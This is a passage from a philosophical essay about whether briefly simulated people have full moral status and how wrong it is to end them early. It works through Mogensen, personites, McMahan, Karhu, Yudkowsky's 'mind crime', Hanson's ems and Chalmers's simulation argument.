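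Many people find his conclusion hard to accept when they imagine running the same simulation at different speeds. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. People then simulate her life several times, including once in less than an hour and once over decades. Because every run feels the same from the inside, every run seems to contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

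Mogensen denies that this follows. He compares one second of perfectly steady pain with two seconds of it. We can pair each moment of the shorter pain with the moment twice as far into the longer one, and a sufferer with no memory beyond a few milliseconds couldn't tell the paired moments apart, yet the longer pain is still worse. He also rejects the argument that the runs must be equal because the computer goes through the same steps each time. Abstract models of computation leave out how long each step takes, but experience unfolds in time, so he thinks those models miss something about the mind too.

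His example refutes the general principle that pains are equally bad if nobody could tell them apart from the inside. It is less clear whether it applies to Simone. A steady pain has nothing to measure except its duration, so a longer one contains more pain. But each run of Simone's life has the same sleepless nights and dentist visits, and the slow run seems to add only longer waits between events. One of Mogensen's online readers makes a similar argument about hardware, that lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the pauses between its steps, and those pauses may matter no more than time spent unconscious. In that case, the fast and slow runs could contain equal amounts of pain even when it is measured in real time. This argument wouldn't apply if a simulator got its extra speed from physically quicker parts, or if experience continued through the pauses, as a screen holds its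 picture until the next one arrives.

Measuring by the clock also requires choosing between a clock inside the simulation and one outside it. If our universe is itself a simulation, using the outside clock would make how bad a headache is depend on the speed of the computer running our universe.

The choice between the two measures could change the answer to the simulation trolley problem. Suppose the five simulated humans run at Nadia's speed and each would lose forty years of experienced time. By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, killing them takes away 200 years. By the simulator's clock, it takes away only 200 hours, while killing the ordinary human takes away forty years. Adding up time by the clock therefore favours killing the five. It would also give more weight to people in slow simulations, since five people running at half ordinary speed would lose 400 years in total. Mogensen's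 argument covers only pleasant and unpleasant experiences, though, and a life contains more than those. He presents it as a challenge to the other side, not as proof that felt duration is irrelevant.

Whichever measure we choose, the result changes because the amount of life at stake changes, while everyone's moral status stays the same. Mogensen would put less weight on the welfare of fast digital minds, but he says the same about the pied flycatcher, a small bird that can see flicker far too fast for humans to notice, and he would treat an ordinary human with an accelerated brain the same way. On his view, none of them has a lower moral status. Their pains get less weight because they are shorter than we thought, and a shorter pain is less bad for anyone.

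### Ten minutes with forty years of memories

A simulation that is short in experienced time is a harder case. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation that contains only you and what you can perceive. It began five minutes ago, and somebody will delete it in five more. He uses the example to show how much of what we believe could be false if we were simulated, but it also raises the question of what we would owe the person inside.

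Suppose a simulated woman named Ruth is sitting at a kitchen table with a cup of tea. She seems to remember forty-three years, including a childhood in Leeds, a nursing degree and a recent quarrel with her sister. None of this happened, and neither Leeds nor the sister exists in her world.

Ruth is conscious and feels the tea burn her tongue. She can also reason, and after thinking about the quarrel she decides that it was partly her fault. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that an artificial mind would have full moral status if it could feel and had the "sapience" of a normal human adult, meaning capacities such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. They also propose that two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came to exist. This principle seems to cover a woman someone made five minutes ago, complete with memories.

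The simulated woman also has plans. She intends to finish her tea and then ring her sister to apologise. She may finish the tea, but she can't make the call. She still has a plan to make it, because she only needs to intend something and work out how to do it, and many people likewise die before making a call they had planned.

Relationships are different, because they require other people. Ruth loves a sister who doesn't exist. She also never earned her degree, and she never said the unkind things she is ashamed of, so she isn't guilty of them. Relationships, achievements and guilt all require a real past, as does most of what she thinks she knows about herself.

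Ruth would lack full status if relationships were necessary for it, but philosophers usually appeal to relationships to explain why someone without an adult's capacities, such as a baby, has full status anyway. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe such relationships as an additional way to qualify, so a person who qualifies another way wouldn't need them. If a patient wakes from a coma with vivid false memories of a husband and children, the nurses don't need to find out about her real past before they treat her pain.

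It does affect Ruth's welfare that her memories are false. Mogensen notes that a minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes of pain isn't as bad as six minutes of pain. In the same way, seeming to remember a happy childhood doesn't give Ruth one. She has spent five minutes drinking tea and feeling regret, and her life lacks the love she thinks it contains, though her tongue hurts as much as anyone's would.

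Chalmers doubts that people like Ruth would be easy to make. To give her detailed memories of a sister, a simulator would probably have to simulate the sister, and then the sister's friends, until the simulation was no longer small. He thinks the easiest very short simulations would contain someone who had just woken up and hadn't yet begun to think about her past. But he accepts that if we are simulated, there is at least a one in ten chance that our simulation is small.

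His point about memories affects Ruth's case. If the simulator copied her memories from a woman in an earlier and larger simulation, then somebody did quarrel with that sister, and Ruth may even be the same woman, restarted. The short-lived copies of Emma that OpenMind plans to make would be similar, since their memories would come from the brains of real volunteers. If the simulator makes somebody who is only half awake, she will have less on her mind than Ruth, but the same is true of ordinary people who have just woken up.

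Some simulations would be too short to contain a person. Mogensen describes an experiment by Herzog and colleagues in which people watched a stream of lines with small sideways shifts. The results suggest that what we consciously see is updated about every 450 milliseconds. If so, a simulation with a tenth of a second of experienced time might not contain one complete experience, and there would be nobody in it to harm. Brevity would matter in that case because it prevented consciousness. Ruth is conscious, and her ten minutes are long enough for more than a thousand such updates.

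A defender of the brevity exception might say that a person is someone who leads a life, and that nobody can do that in ten minutes. But Ruth is able to lead one, and would if the computer stayed on. On the defender's view, if the simulator changed his mind in the tenth minute and let her run for another fifty years, his decision would make the burn she had in the third minute matter more.

### Personites

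It seems natural to reply that Ruth's moral status in her third minute depends only on what she is like in herself. The philosopher Mark Johnston holds a principle of this kind. *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality* (Dorr and Hawthorne 2024) reports it as the principle that a being's moral status cannot depend on what happens after the being ceases to exist. A stronger version adds that it cannot depend on what happened before the being began. These principles would protect Ruth's status, but Johnston argues that ideas like them have terrible consequences when combined with a popular theory of how people last through time.

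According to that theory, people are spread out in time much as they are in space. Your childhood is a part of you, as your left arm is. So is the part of you that began at nine o'clock this morning and ended at ten past. Johnston calls these shorter-lived, person-like parts *personites*. Suppose Hannah has lived for forty-three years in a large simulation, where she really does have a sister and a nursing degree. One morning she sits at her kitchen table, and for ten minutes everything about her is exactly as it is with Ruth, so that ten-minute part of Hannah perfectly matches the whole of Ruth.

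Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out Johnston's argument like this:

1. Every possible person has moral status.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, either both have moral status or neither does.
3. Every personite is exactly like some possible person.
4. So every personite has moral status.

Step 3 requires that a person could begin fully formed and end without warning. Johnston's examples are someone who emerges from a chemical swamp and the goddess Athena, who sprang from the head of Zeus. Ruth is an equally good example. So anyone who says Ruth has full status because of what she is like in herself seems committed to saying the same about ten minutes of Hannah.

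If personites have moral status, much ordinary behaviour is wrong. Noonan's *The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply* gives the example of Hannah, who learns a difficult language before going abroad. Countless personites labour over the grammar and cease to exist before the trip. Kaiserman adds that when she keeps a promise, she forces personites who came into existence after she made it to do something they never agreed to.

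Personites would also make the length of a life matter again. If we count only the stretches of life made up of whole minutes, a stretch that includes Ruth's fifth minute can begin in any of five minutes and end in any of six. That makes 5 × 6 = 30 beings with moral status, including Ruth, who all feel the tea burn. Hannah has lived for about 22.6 million minutes. If she will live for another forty years, she has about 21 million left, and the same multiplication gives roughly 475 trillion beings who feel her burn. If each of them counts, we should cool Hannah's tongue before those of a trillion people like Ruth. We should also put Hannah before most children and most old people, because the number is highest in the middle of a long life.

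Someone who thinks that duration is irrelevant to moral status therefore faces a difficulty whether or not she thinks status depends only on what a being is like in itself. If it does, personites seem to count, and long lives then contain far more beings who count. If she avoids this by letting status also depend on what comes before and after the being, she has to explain why a short life can't lower it.

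Reversing Johnston's argument gives a defender of the brevity exception a better case than a threshold does, but it would also deny moral status to anyone who could have lived a little longer. The reversed argument starts from the plausible claim that ten minutes of Hannah's life do not have a moral status of their own, in addition to hers. Ruth is exactly like those ten minutes, so she has no moral status either. But if Hannah dies at eighty-three, she will be exactly like the first eighty-three years of a possible woman who lives to eighty-four, so by the same reasoning Hannah has no moral status.

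Johnston concludes that there are no personites and that the theory that implies them is false. Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, says we must give up either personites or some central parts of ordinary moral thinking. If we give up personites, there is only one person to count at each kitchen table.

Kaiserman prefers to keep the personites and change our view of which things are people. On the *stage theory*, which he favours, a person is a momentary stage, and "Hannah will go abroad" is true because a later stage, related to her in the right way, is abroad. Personites consist of many stages and people do not, so no personite is exactly like a person, and step 3 fails. This theory is very favourable to Ruth, because at any moment she and Hannah are each a single stage, and neither is longer than the other.

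Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, objects that the stage theory keeps all the same objects and only changes which of them we call people. He thinks the problem also arises with cats, and so has nothing to do with time or ethics. Tibbles is a cat with a tail, and Tib is a cat exactly like him except that she has no tail. Tibbles minus his tail is exactly like Tib, yet we don't conclude that Tibbles contains a second cat. Kowalczyk suggests that a thing can be exactly like a cat without being one if it is part of a cat. Similarly, a personite can be exactly like a person but have no moral status of its own, because it is part of somebody who has it.

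He isn't sure he has found exactly the right rule, and he gives an awkward example himself. Being a lightweight cat seems to depend only on what the cat is like, but an exact duplicate of a lightweight cat could be part of a heavy cat, and then it wouldn't be a cat at all. Some rule of this kind seems right, though, and it doesn't affect Ruth's status, because she isn't part of a longer-lived person. If the simulator lets her run for another fifty years, her first ten minutes will become part of a longer life, but that life will still be Ruth's, and she will have had her status throughout. Kowalczyk also argues that much of ordinary ethics could survive even if personites did have moral status.

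Dorr and Hawthorne deny that personites are conscious. They think we have about as much reason to believe that only one conscious being is in Hannah's chair as that only one person is. Another reply, which Pautz suggests in *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites*, is that having moral status means having a right not to be mistreated by any *distinct* individual. Hannah presumably isn't distinct from her own parts in the relevant way, so she doesn't wrong them by studying grammar. Ruth's simulator can't use this excuse, since he is plainly distinct from her.

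These philosophers disagree about what people are, but none of their replies depends on how short a personite is. The first eighty-two years of Hannah's life are also a personite, and there is no more reason to give them a separate moral status than to give one to her ten minutes at the table. Ruth differs from both because she is a whole person, even though she exists only briefly.

### A baby who lives for a day

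Some ordinary human lives are also very short. Suppose a baby girl is born in the morning with a fatal condition and dies that night. She has almost no past or future, and she sleeps through most of her life. Few people would say that her pain mattered less than the same pain in a baby who will live to ninety. If full moral status required a lifespan of at least a year, her pain would matter less. Lowering the minimum to an hour would avoid this result and still exclude Ruth, but she would qualify if somebody ran her for two days, which is longer than the baby lived.

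Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe babies as borderline cases because they don't yet have sapience, and report that some people deny full moral status to human beings who lack it. But that reason for ranking the baby lower doesn't apply to Ruth, who can reason as well as most of us.

Those who think that the baby has full status need to find something she has that Ruth lacks. One common suggestion is that the baby belongs to a kind whose members normally become sapient. Ruth does too, unless the kind must be biological, and that requirement would also exclude simulated people who live to ninety. The baby may have parents who love her, but the nurses would have to treat her pain even if her parents had abandoned her. She may also seem to have a potential that Ruth lacks, since she would have grown up if the doctors had known how to cure her. But Ruth would live for decades if someone left the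 computer on, which people already know how to do.

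## How wrong it is to kill someone whose simulation was about to end

Ruth may matter as much as anyone, but killing her could still be less wrong than killing most people, because she has only minutes left to live. Some people would say the same about a hospital patient with an hour to live. Pavel's laboratory plans to delete him on his fortieth birthday. Suppose the deletion is due at nine in the morning, but a technician who wants to go home early deletes him at eight. How wrong is it to take away someone's last hour?

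### What an early death takes away

According to the *deprivation account*, death is bad for people because they lose the good life they would otherwise have had. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that we object to this loss, not to the state of being dead. Most of us wouldn't mind spending three hundred years frozen if we then got the rest of our lives, and few of us regret the centuries before we were born. Dying today would also seem to us about as bad as falling into a coma today and dying twenty years later without waking. On this view, Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82.

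On this account, the technician takes one hour from Pavel. Someone of the same age who is killed but would have lived to eighty loses forty years, or 350,640 hours (40 × 8,766). If the wrongness of a killing were proportional to the loss, murdering that person would be about 350,000 times as wrong as deleting Pavel an hour early.

Counting the years lost may be too simple. Don Marquis argued that abortion is wrong because it deprives a foetus of a future like ours. According to *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019), McMahan disagrees because an early embryo has no psychology to connect it with the person it would become. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan says that if we counted only years, the worst time to die would be just after we began to exist, which he finds deeply implausible. He thinks the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how large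 the good is and how closely her mind now is connected with her mind at that later time. These connections include memories, lasting character traits, and desires that she will later satisfy.

These connections usually weaken with time, so this account reduces the larger of the two losses. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve every twenty years. Forty lost years would then count as

∫₀⁴⁰ 2^(−*t*/20) d*t* ≈ 21.6 years,

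or about 190,000 hours, while Pavel's hour would count almost in full. The gap is still enormous. The account doesn't make Ruth's loss any smaller, though she is as new as an embryo. She already has an adult's plans, such as the call to her sister.

### Whether every killing is equally wrong

If a nurse smothered a patient who had an hour to live, most people would call it murder. They wouldn't think it 350,000 times less serious than murdering someone who had 40 years to live.

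McMahan (1992), in *Preferences, Death, and Killing*, assumed that, other things being equal, the wrongness of a killing varies with how bad the death is for the victim. He later gave this up for persons. According to a review of his book *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he noticed that people's interests in living on vary dramatically, but that we don't judge their murders more or less wrong to match. In his more recent essay, McMahan describes someone who has at most a day to live and will spend it lying in bed. Killing him painlessly would frustrate hardly any interest, but McMahan thinks it would still be seriously wrong because it fails to respect an autonomous person.

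The general claim, which he calls the *Equal Wrongness Thesis*, is that killing a person is equally wrong whatever the victim's age, intelligence or popularity, and however much the death harms him. If that is right, deleting Pavel at eight was as wrong as murdering anyone else.

Karhu explains in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong* that the thesis concerns how hard each killing would be to justify on its own, and McMahan accepts that if we had to kill either a young person or an old one, we should kill the old one. Similarly, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that we might give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she would benefit more, though both have the same moral status. So someone who believes the thesis could still take into account how long people have left to live when choosing in the simulation trolley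 problem.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court once ruled on a case close to Pavel's. Parliament had passed a law letting the authorities shoot down a hijacked airliner that terrorists were about to use as a weapon. The passengers would almost certainly have died soon anyway, but the court ruled against the law, saying that human life has the same constitutional protection however long it will last.

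Karhu thinks the thesis behind such reasoning leads to an absurd result:

1. Killing someone with a month to live is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for the last month of her life.
2. Knocking her out for her last month is as wrong as knocking somebody out for a month in midlife.
3. If all killings are equally wrong, killing someone with a month to live is as wrong as killing someone with fifty good years left.
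4. So if all killings are equally wrong, knocking someone unconscious for a month in midlife is as wrong as killing someone with fifty good years left.

He supports step 1 by comparing two injuries. One destroys the parts of the brain that store a person's psychology, and the other destroys only the part she needs to wake up. Neither victim will ever be conscious again, and it is hard to believe that inflicting the second injury is less wrong because the victim's memories are still there.

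For step 2, he imagines two drugs. The fast one immediately knocks people out for a month. The slow one knocks them out for the last month of their lives. Dylan is 999 months old, Calvin and his twin Caleb are 500 months old, and all three will live for exactly 1,000 months. Giving Dylan the fast drug seems as wrong as giving Calvin the slow one, because each man misses his last month. Giving Calvin the slow drug also seems as wrong as giving Caleb the fast one, because each misses one of his 500 remaining months. So giving Dylan the fast drug is as wrong as giving it to Caleb.

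By the same reasoning, deleting Pavel an hour early was about as wrong as drugging a twenty-year-old so that he is unconscious for an hour, which would be assault but not murder.

A defender of the thesis will probably resist the comparison between the twins because Caleb wakes up again and Calvin doesn't. Frances Kamm thinks death is bad partly because everything is then over for the person, whatever else death takes away. Karhu replies that if this were a large additional harm, it could make a short, happy life bad overall. If it were bad enough to outweigh three happy years, a child who died after two happy years would have been better off never living. He doubts it could outweigh even one happy day.

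His reply limits how much additional harm death can do, but McMahan's case rests on respect. Someone who makes sure that a man never wakes again seems to show a contempt for him that goes beyond making him miss a month. That gives us some reason to reject step 2, though hardly enough to make every killing equally wrong. A more moderate view would give the wrongness of a killing two parts,

wrongness = *R* + *L*,

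where *R* is the same for every person and *L* is what the victim loses. Suppose *R* is as weighty as the loss of twenty years. Killing someone with forty years left then scores 60, and deleting Pavel an hour early scores just over 20. It is a third as wrong as the other murder, which is still very wrong. The figure of twenty is arbitrary, but any large value of *R* has a similar effect.

Even without a fixed part, Karhu's own view might imply that killing Ruth is seriously wrong. He imagines two alien species, one that lives for two years and one that lives for a thousand. Knocking a newborn alien unconscious for a year seems much worse if it belongs to the short-lived species. He suggests that the wrongness may depend on the proportion of total conscious life the victim loses. If that also holds for killing, deleting Ruth after nine of her ten minutes takes a tenth of her life, the same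 proportion as taking eight years from someone who would have lived to eighty. It is hard to believe that a minute could matter so much, but anyone who says that killing Ruth is less wrong because she has little time left needs to explain why having lived so briefly doesn't make it worse.

### Who sets the schedule

The laboratory chose to delete Pavel at nine o'clock and could cancel the deletion, so he was unlike a dying patient whose tumour would kill him whatever anybody did.

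Suppose a man poisons his aunt on Monday with something that will kill her on Friday. He has the antidote but doesn't give it to her, and on Thursday he shoots her. He can't defend himself by saying that the shot shortened her life by only one day. She had one day left only because he was withholding the antidote, which he could have given her at any time.

Similarly, the laboratory can't say that Pavel lost only an hour. If it hadn't deleted him at eight, it would have deleted him at nine, and he would have lost forty years. He still lost those years when it deleted him earlier. We should compare what happened to him with everything the laboratory could have done, including leaving the computer on. Karhu thinks the difference a killer makes is what matters, even if something else would soon have killed the victim, but in his examples the other cause is independent of the killer.

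The schedule can count for more when the killer doesn't control it. A burglar who destroys Pavel's computer at eight takes the hour Pavel was sure of and whatever chance he had of a reprieve. If *p* is the probability that the laboratory would have relented and let him live to eighty, his expected loss in hours is

1 + 350,640 × *p*.

With a one in a thousand chance of a reprieve, that comes to about 352 hours, nearly all of it from the reprieve.

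The person steering the trolley is usually in the burglar's position. Suppose each of the five simulated humans is due for deletion in an hour and would live another forty years if reprieved, while the one ordinary human has forty years left. If we count only expected hours of life, the five together have more to lose whenever *p*, the chance of a reprieve, is above about one fifth. So before deciding that the five have almost nothing to lose, the person steering should find out who set the schedule and whether they might change it. The laboratory cannot use the short schedule as an excuse, because it can make *p* equal to 1 by cancelling the deletion.

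One objection is that we could make almost any death look terrible by imagining a longer life. For example, a woman of 95 would have lived to 150 if a suitable medicine existed. Nagel raises this difficulty about his own account and doesn't settle it. He says we need some limit on how remote a possible future can be for its loss to count as a misfortune, and notes that blindness is no misfortune for a mole. But he also points out that a life seems to have no fixed end to the person living it, so even an inevitable death cuts off something good.

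Wherever we draw the limit, Pavel's forty years should fall within it. When discussing how much potential an AI has, Bostrom and Shulman contrast a system that only needs an arbitrary restriction removed with a boulder that someone would have to rebuild completely. Pavel is like the restricted system. His life ends at forty because somebody typed a date into a file, and he needs no new medicine to reach forty-one.

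The case is different if the simulation really can't continue. Suppose Pavel's computer is on a spacecraft that will fall into the sun at nine, and nobody can transmit his data in time. He then has an hour to live in the same sense as the patient, and whoever deletes him at eight takes only that hour from him. The killing may still be seriously wrong, but McMahan would have to appeal to respect to explain why.

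More often, continuing the simulation would be possible but expensive. If another year of Pavel's life costs as much as treating a thousand sick children, the laboratory may be justified in stopping him, but the cost doesn't make his loss any smaller. The laboratory needs a reason strong enough to justify taking forty years from him, and wanting to use the computer for something slightly more profitable isn't strong enough. It also can't excuse the deletion by saying that he would never have existed if it hadn't simulated him.

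Instead of running Pavel or deleting him, the laboratory could also save him to a disk until somebody can afford to run him. This would help him only if somebody later ran him. Karhu imagines that someone is killed and that a rare drug could revive her, but the drug's only owner will certainly never use it. He thinks the drug's existence doesn't make killing her any less wrong. If he is right, saving Pavel to a disk that nobody will ever read is as bad as deleting him.

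Whether the laboratory kills anyone by letting the run expire depends on how the simulation ends. If a technician has set a timer that erases Pavel at nine, she kills him, just as she would if she had left a bomb in his kitchen. A colleague who watches the timer run out when she could cancel it lets him die. If nobody has set a timer and the laboratory merely stops renewing the hourly lease on its computers, it seems more natural to say that the laboratory lets Pavel die.

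Many people think letting someone die is less wrong than killing him, partly because saving people can demand a lot of us and partly because we usually aren't responsible for the danger they are in. Neither reason applies to the laboratory if the lease is cheap. Like the captain who took a passenger out to sea, the laboratory put Pavel in a position where he needs its help.

### People who last as long as a prediction

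Some simulated people might exist only because a computer was trying to predict somebody else. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* gave an early warning about this, comparing the prediction of people with the prediction of planets. Early astronomers described the planets' movements with combinations of circles, but later astronomers made much better predictions by calculating, moment by moment, where a simplified version of each planet would be. An AI might use the same method to predict human beings. Its best model of a man who talks about his own experiences might be detailed enough to be a person, though not necessarily the same person.

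Such an AI would probably try many models and throw away those that predicted badly. Yudkowsky worries that it could create trillions of people who "die when they are disproven". He says anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too. Bostrom later called this kind of harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them.

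Even if the people in these models never suffer, their deaths could be a serious wrong. Arbital's *Mindcrime* discusses an AI whose conscious parts never feel pain but die whenever the AI replaces them. It ranks this as a less severe catastrophe than one with suffering, but still one that many of us would want to avoid.

These people lose the time they could have lived if the computer had kept running. Each model runs until it has made its prediction, which is as long as anyone ever intended. But if we measured their losses against that schedule, an AI could discard a trillion people and none of them would count as losing even a minute. That can't be right, for the same reason that the poisoner can't say he took only a day from his aunt.

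It might be impossible, though, to keep all the simulated people running. Giving a trillion people eighty years each would take eighty trillion years of experienced time. Arbital suggests that an AI that couldn't avoid simulating a few people might at least store them instead of discarding them, and give them happy lives while they ran. Storing trillions of people might do little good, because there might never be enough computers to restart them. It would be best for the designers to stop the AI from simulating people at all.

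For this they would need what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that returns 0 or 1 for every program. It must return 1 for every program that is a person and may return either for the rest, so a 0 guarantees that the program isn't a person. A test that always returned 1 would meet the definition but would be useless, because it would never clear a program to run. Yudkowsky admits that he has no useful test to offer. One of Arbital's readers points out that a sufficiently thorough test might also create people while checking whether a program contained any.

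*Mental Models Of People Can Be People*, a post on LessWrong, extends the worry to novelists. Its author used to write fiction and could hold long conversations with the characters. It argues that characters imagined in enough detail are probably conscious, that such a character dies when the mind imagining it stops running it for ever, and that creating one only to end it is therefore a form of murder. It seems doubtful that imagining someone creates a second conscious being, and several readers said that when they imagine a character's anger, only they feel it. But one reply would apply equally to simulated people who are certainly conscious.

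One reader argues that death is usually bad because dying hurts, people see it coming and are afraid, and it damages other people's lives. The reader then imagines someone who pops into existence, has a nice life, never fears death, and vanishes instantly and painlessly, and doubts very much that this is worse than if she had never existed. The author answers that death is bad in itself, even if it is painless and nobody notices. The reader asks why anyone should accept that as a basic principle, and they don't resolve the disagreement.

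The deprivation account shows what both the author and the reader leave out. A painless death that nobody notices can be bad because the victim would have had more good life, so the author doesn't need to treat the badness of death as a basic principle. Comparing a life with no life helps us decide whether to create someone, as with Pavel, but not whether to end that person's life later. The reader may be right that the short life is better than nothing, but this doesn't show that ending it is harmless.

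The author later agrees that a life can be worth starting even though it will end, and isn't against having children, for example. But the author thinks that whoever creates someone must try to give her the best life they can. For an imagined person, that includes keeping her alive for as long as her creator lives.

### Copies whose original survives

Another reader of *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* thinks an imagined companion loses less by dying than we do, because her memories stay in the head of the person who imagined her. Something similar might be true of the short-lived workers in *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book predicting what a society of ems would be like. Most of his ems are temporary copies whose lives end when they finish a short task.

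Suppose an em called Leila copies herself at nine. The copy spends three hours translating a contract, and at noon somebody deletes the copy. The original Leila carries on with her life. Has someone died, or has Leila merely failed to remember some translating?

There is a good argument that nobody has died. Surgeons sometimes give patients a sedative that leaves them awake but unable to remember the operation afterwards, and we don't think a person dies when the drug wears off. Now suppose the company had paused Leila at nine, run the copy until noon, deleted the copy and then restarted Leila. This would look much like losing three hours of memory. In the original story Leila runs all morning, but that doesn't change what happens to the copy, who may not even know whether Leila is paused. It is hard to see how leaving Leila running could turn a loss of memory into a death.

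McMahan would probably disagree. He thinks that mental states at different times are connected in the way that matters only if they are states of the same functioning brain. If someone destroyed his body and created a perfect replica at the same moment, he would have no more reason to look forward to the replica's life as he does his own than to look forward to a stranger's that way. For ems, the nearest equivalent to the same brain is presumably the same continuously running computer, so Leila's afternoon would be no consolation to the copy.

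In his early work, Parfit held that the cause of the psychological connection doesn't matter, so a replica would be as good as ordinary survival. Bostrom and Shulman take a similar view when they say that moving from one computer to another can give someone what she wants from survival. But unlike Parfit's replica, which remembers everything up to the moment of destruction, Leila remembers nothing the copy did after nine. So even on Parfit's view, the copy loses something, and she loses more the longer she runs. After three hours, almost everything she cares about continues in Leila. After ten years in which she has married and changed her mind about religion, it would be absurd to say that she had lost only some memories.

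So a short run can make ending a simulated person less serious if her original survives. This doesn't apply to Pavel, because no other version of him carries on. It applies to Ruth only if her memories come from a real woman who is still alive.

If deleting the copy only erases her memories, she loses the three hours she has already had. If it kills her, she loses the life she could have had after noon, perhaps forty years. So it would be odd for Leila's employer to say that the deletion is a death, but a minor one because the copy was only three hours old.

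Leila agreed to the arrangement and the copy remembers agreeing, but that wouldn't entitle anyone to kill the copy if, at five to twelve, she begged to go on living. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that consent may not protect digital minds reliably. If employers want workers who will accept anything, one unusually compliant person could copy herself until her copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Hanson's ems earn barely enough to live on, so a copy who changed her mind might be unable to pay to keep running that afternoon.

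### Many brief lives or one long one

Suppose a simulator can run a total of eighty years of experienced time. She could give all of it to one person or create about 4.2 million people who live for ten minutes each. Bostrom and Shulman think that the amount of conscious experience grows with both the number of people who have it and how long it lasts. If every minute is equally pleasant, the two plans therefore produce the same amount of pleasure.

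But one plan involves 4.2 million deaths and the other involves one. If each death is as bad as ten happy minutes are good, the short lives have a total value of zero, while the long life is worth almost as much as before. Karhu's happy day doesn't rule this out, since the harm of a death could outweigh ten happy minutes and still be far too small to outweigh a happy day.

The minutes also wouldn't be equally good. Nagel points out that some of what is good or bad in a life, such as success and failure, is a process that doesn't belong to any single moment. Nobody can raise a child or get over a serious quarrel in ten minutes. McMahan adds that death can be bad partly because it affects the meaning and value of the life before it. If someone who lives for ten minutes spends nine of them planning a novel, her death may mean that most of her life was wasted.

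Somewhat longer lives, such as eighty lives of a year each, would avoid much of this. A year is long enough for a friendship, and some people might prefer that eighty people each live for a year than that one person live for all eighty. This may be a reasonable choice before anybody exists.

The choice changes once the simulator has started running someone. McMahan argues that creating a person can be good for her but can't be *better* for her, because not creating her is worse for nobody. He thinks that, in some cases at least, we have a stronger reason to make someone better off than to produce the same amount of wellbeing by creating someone new. Suppose the simulator runs the eighty people one after another on the same computer. When the first woman's year is up, the simulator can give her a second year or start the next person. Starting the next person takes from the first woman all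 the years she could have had, whereas if she keeps running, the next person never exists and so loses nothing. So even if the plan looked fair at the beginning, the simulator has a good reason to abandon it after a year.

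## The argument from the simulated side

So far we have mostly looked at simulated people from outside, as a simulator would. Chalmers asks us to change places. In *Reality+* he first asks whether, if we are in a simulation, our simulators may kill five of us to save one of them, and he answers that they may not, even if they have the power to do it. Later he asks why the fact that we aren't in the top-level universe should "make killing us more morally acceptable". He leaves this as a question, but it seems to stand for an argument:

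1. If living outside the top-level universe lowers a person's moral status, then, if we are simulated, killing us is less wrong than killing our simulators.
2. If we are simulated, killing us is not less wrong than killing our simulators.
3. So living outside the top-level universe does not lower a person's moral status.

Premise 1 holds only if our simulators live at the top level, since otherwise their location would give them no advantage over us. It also has to compare killings that are alike in every other way. Chalmers's choice between five of us and one simulator doesn't do this, because someone who thinks each of us counts half as much as a simulator can still say that five of us outweigh one. The comparison should therefore be between one of us and one simulator. Tom drives a bus in Cardiff. Orla lives in the top-level universe, where she helps run the simulation that contains Cardiff.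 Their lives are equally good, and they have the same number of years left. If the location exception is true, killing Tom to save Orla is less wrong than killing Orla to save Tom.

### What follows from the premises

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises if they are read as plain "if" statements. Suppose that if Dana took the new job, then if she moved house, she moved to Oslo. Suppose also that if she moved house, she didn't move to Oslo. We can't infer that she turned the job down, because she may have taken it and not moved. Likewise, Chalmers's premises show only that either the location exception is false or we aren't simulated. A defender who is sure that we live in the top-level universe can accept both premises and keep the exception.

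To rule this out, the argument must assume that moral principles hold in every possible case. Whether living at the top gives people a higher status can't depend on where we happen to live, just as the wrongness of torture doesn't. So the exception must also give the right answer about a possible world in which people like us are simulated. If it gives the wrong answer there, it is false everywhere, including in a universe that nobody simulates. The argument therefore also assumes that people like us could be simulated, but not that we are. We often test principles against hypothetical cases. For example, someone who thinks we must always keep our promises has to consider a promise to help with a murder, even if nobody has ever made one.

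Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen, think that even the most basic moral principles might have been different. The argument can allow for this, because we can keep our own moral principles, whatever they are, change only which universe runs on whose computer, and ask what those principles imply about the people inside.

Another doubt is whether *we* could have been simulated. Saul Kripke argued that nobody could have had different parents. If he is right and Tom's parents are unsimulated, then no simulated man could have been Tom. But the argument only needs a simulated man whose life is just like Tom's. And if we don't know whether we are simulated, we can suppose that we and our parents always have been, which doesn't require anyone to have had a different origin.

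We can also put the argument in terms of probability. Let *L* be the claim that the location exception is true, *S* the claim that people at the top level are simulating us, and *W* the claim that killing us is less wrong than killing them. By premise 1, *W* is true whenever *L* and *S* both are, so

P(*L* | *S*) ≤ P(*W* | *S*).

Finding out where we live shouldn't by itself make a basic moral principle more or less likely to be true, so P(*L* | *S*) is the same as P(*L*), and

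P(*L*) ≤ P(*W* | *S*).

Someone who is 90% confident that killing us would be no less wrong if we were simulated can therefore give the location exception at most a 10% chance of being true. This limit holds however likely we are to be simulated, as long as the chance isn't zero.

### How sure anyone can be of living at the top

A defender who rejects this reasoning can still fall back on her confidence that we aren't simulated. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument makes it harder to be confident of that. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, considers civilisations that become advanced enough to run "ancestor-simulations", each of which reproduces the entire mental history of a species like ours. Let *p* be the fraction of human-level civilisations that get this far, and *n* the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of these goes on to run. If a simulated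 history contains about as many people as an original one, then the fraction of all such people who are simulated is

*pn* / (*pn* + 1).

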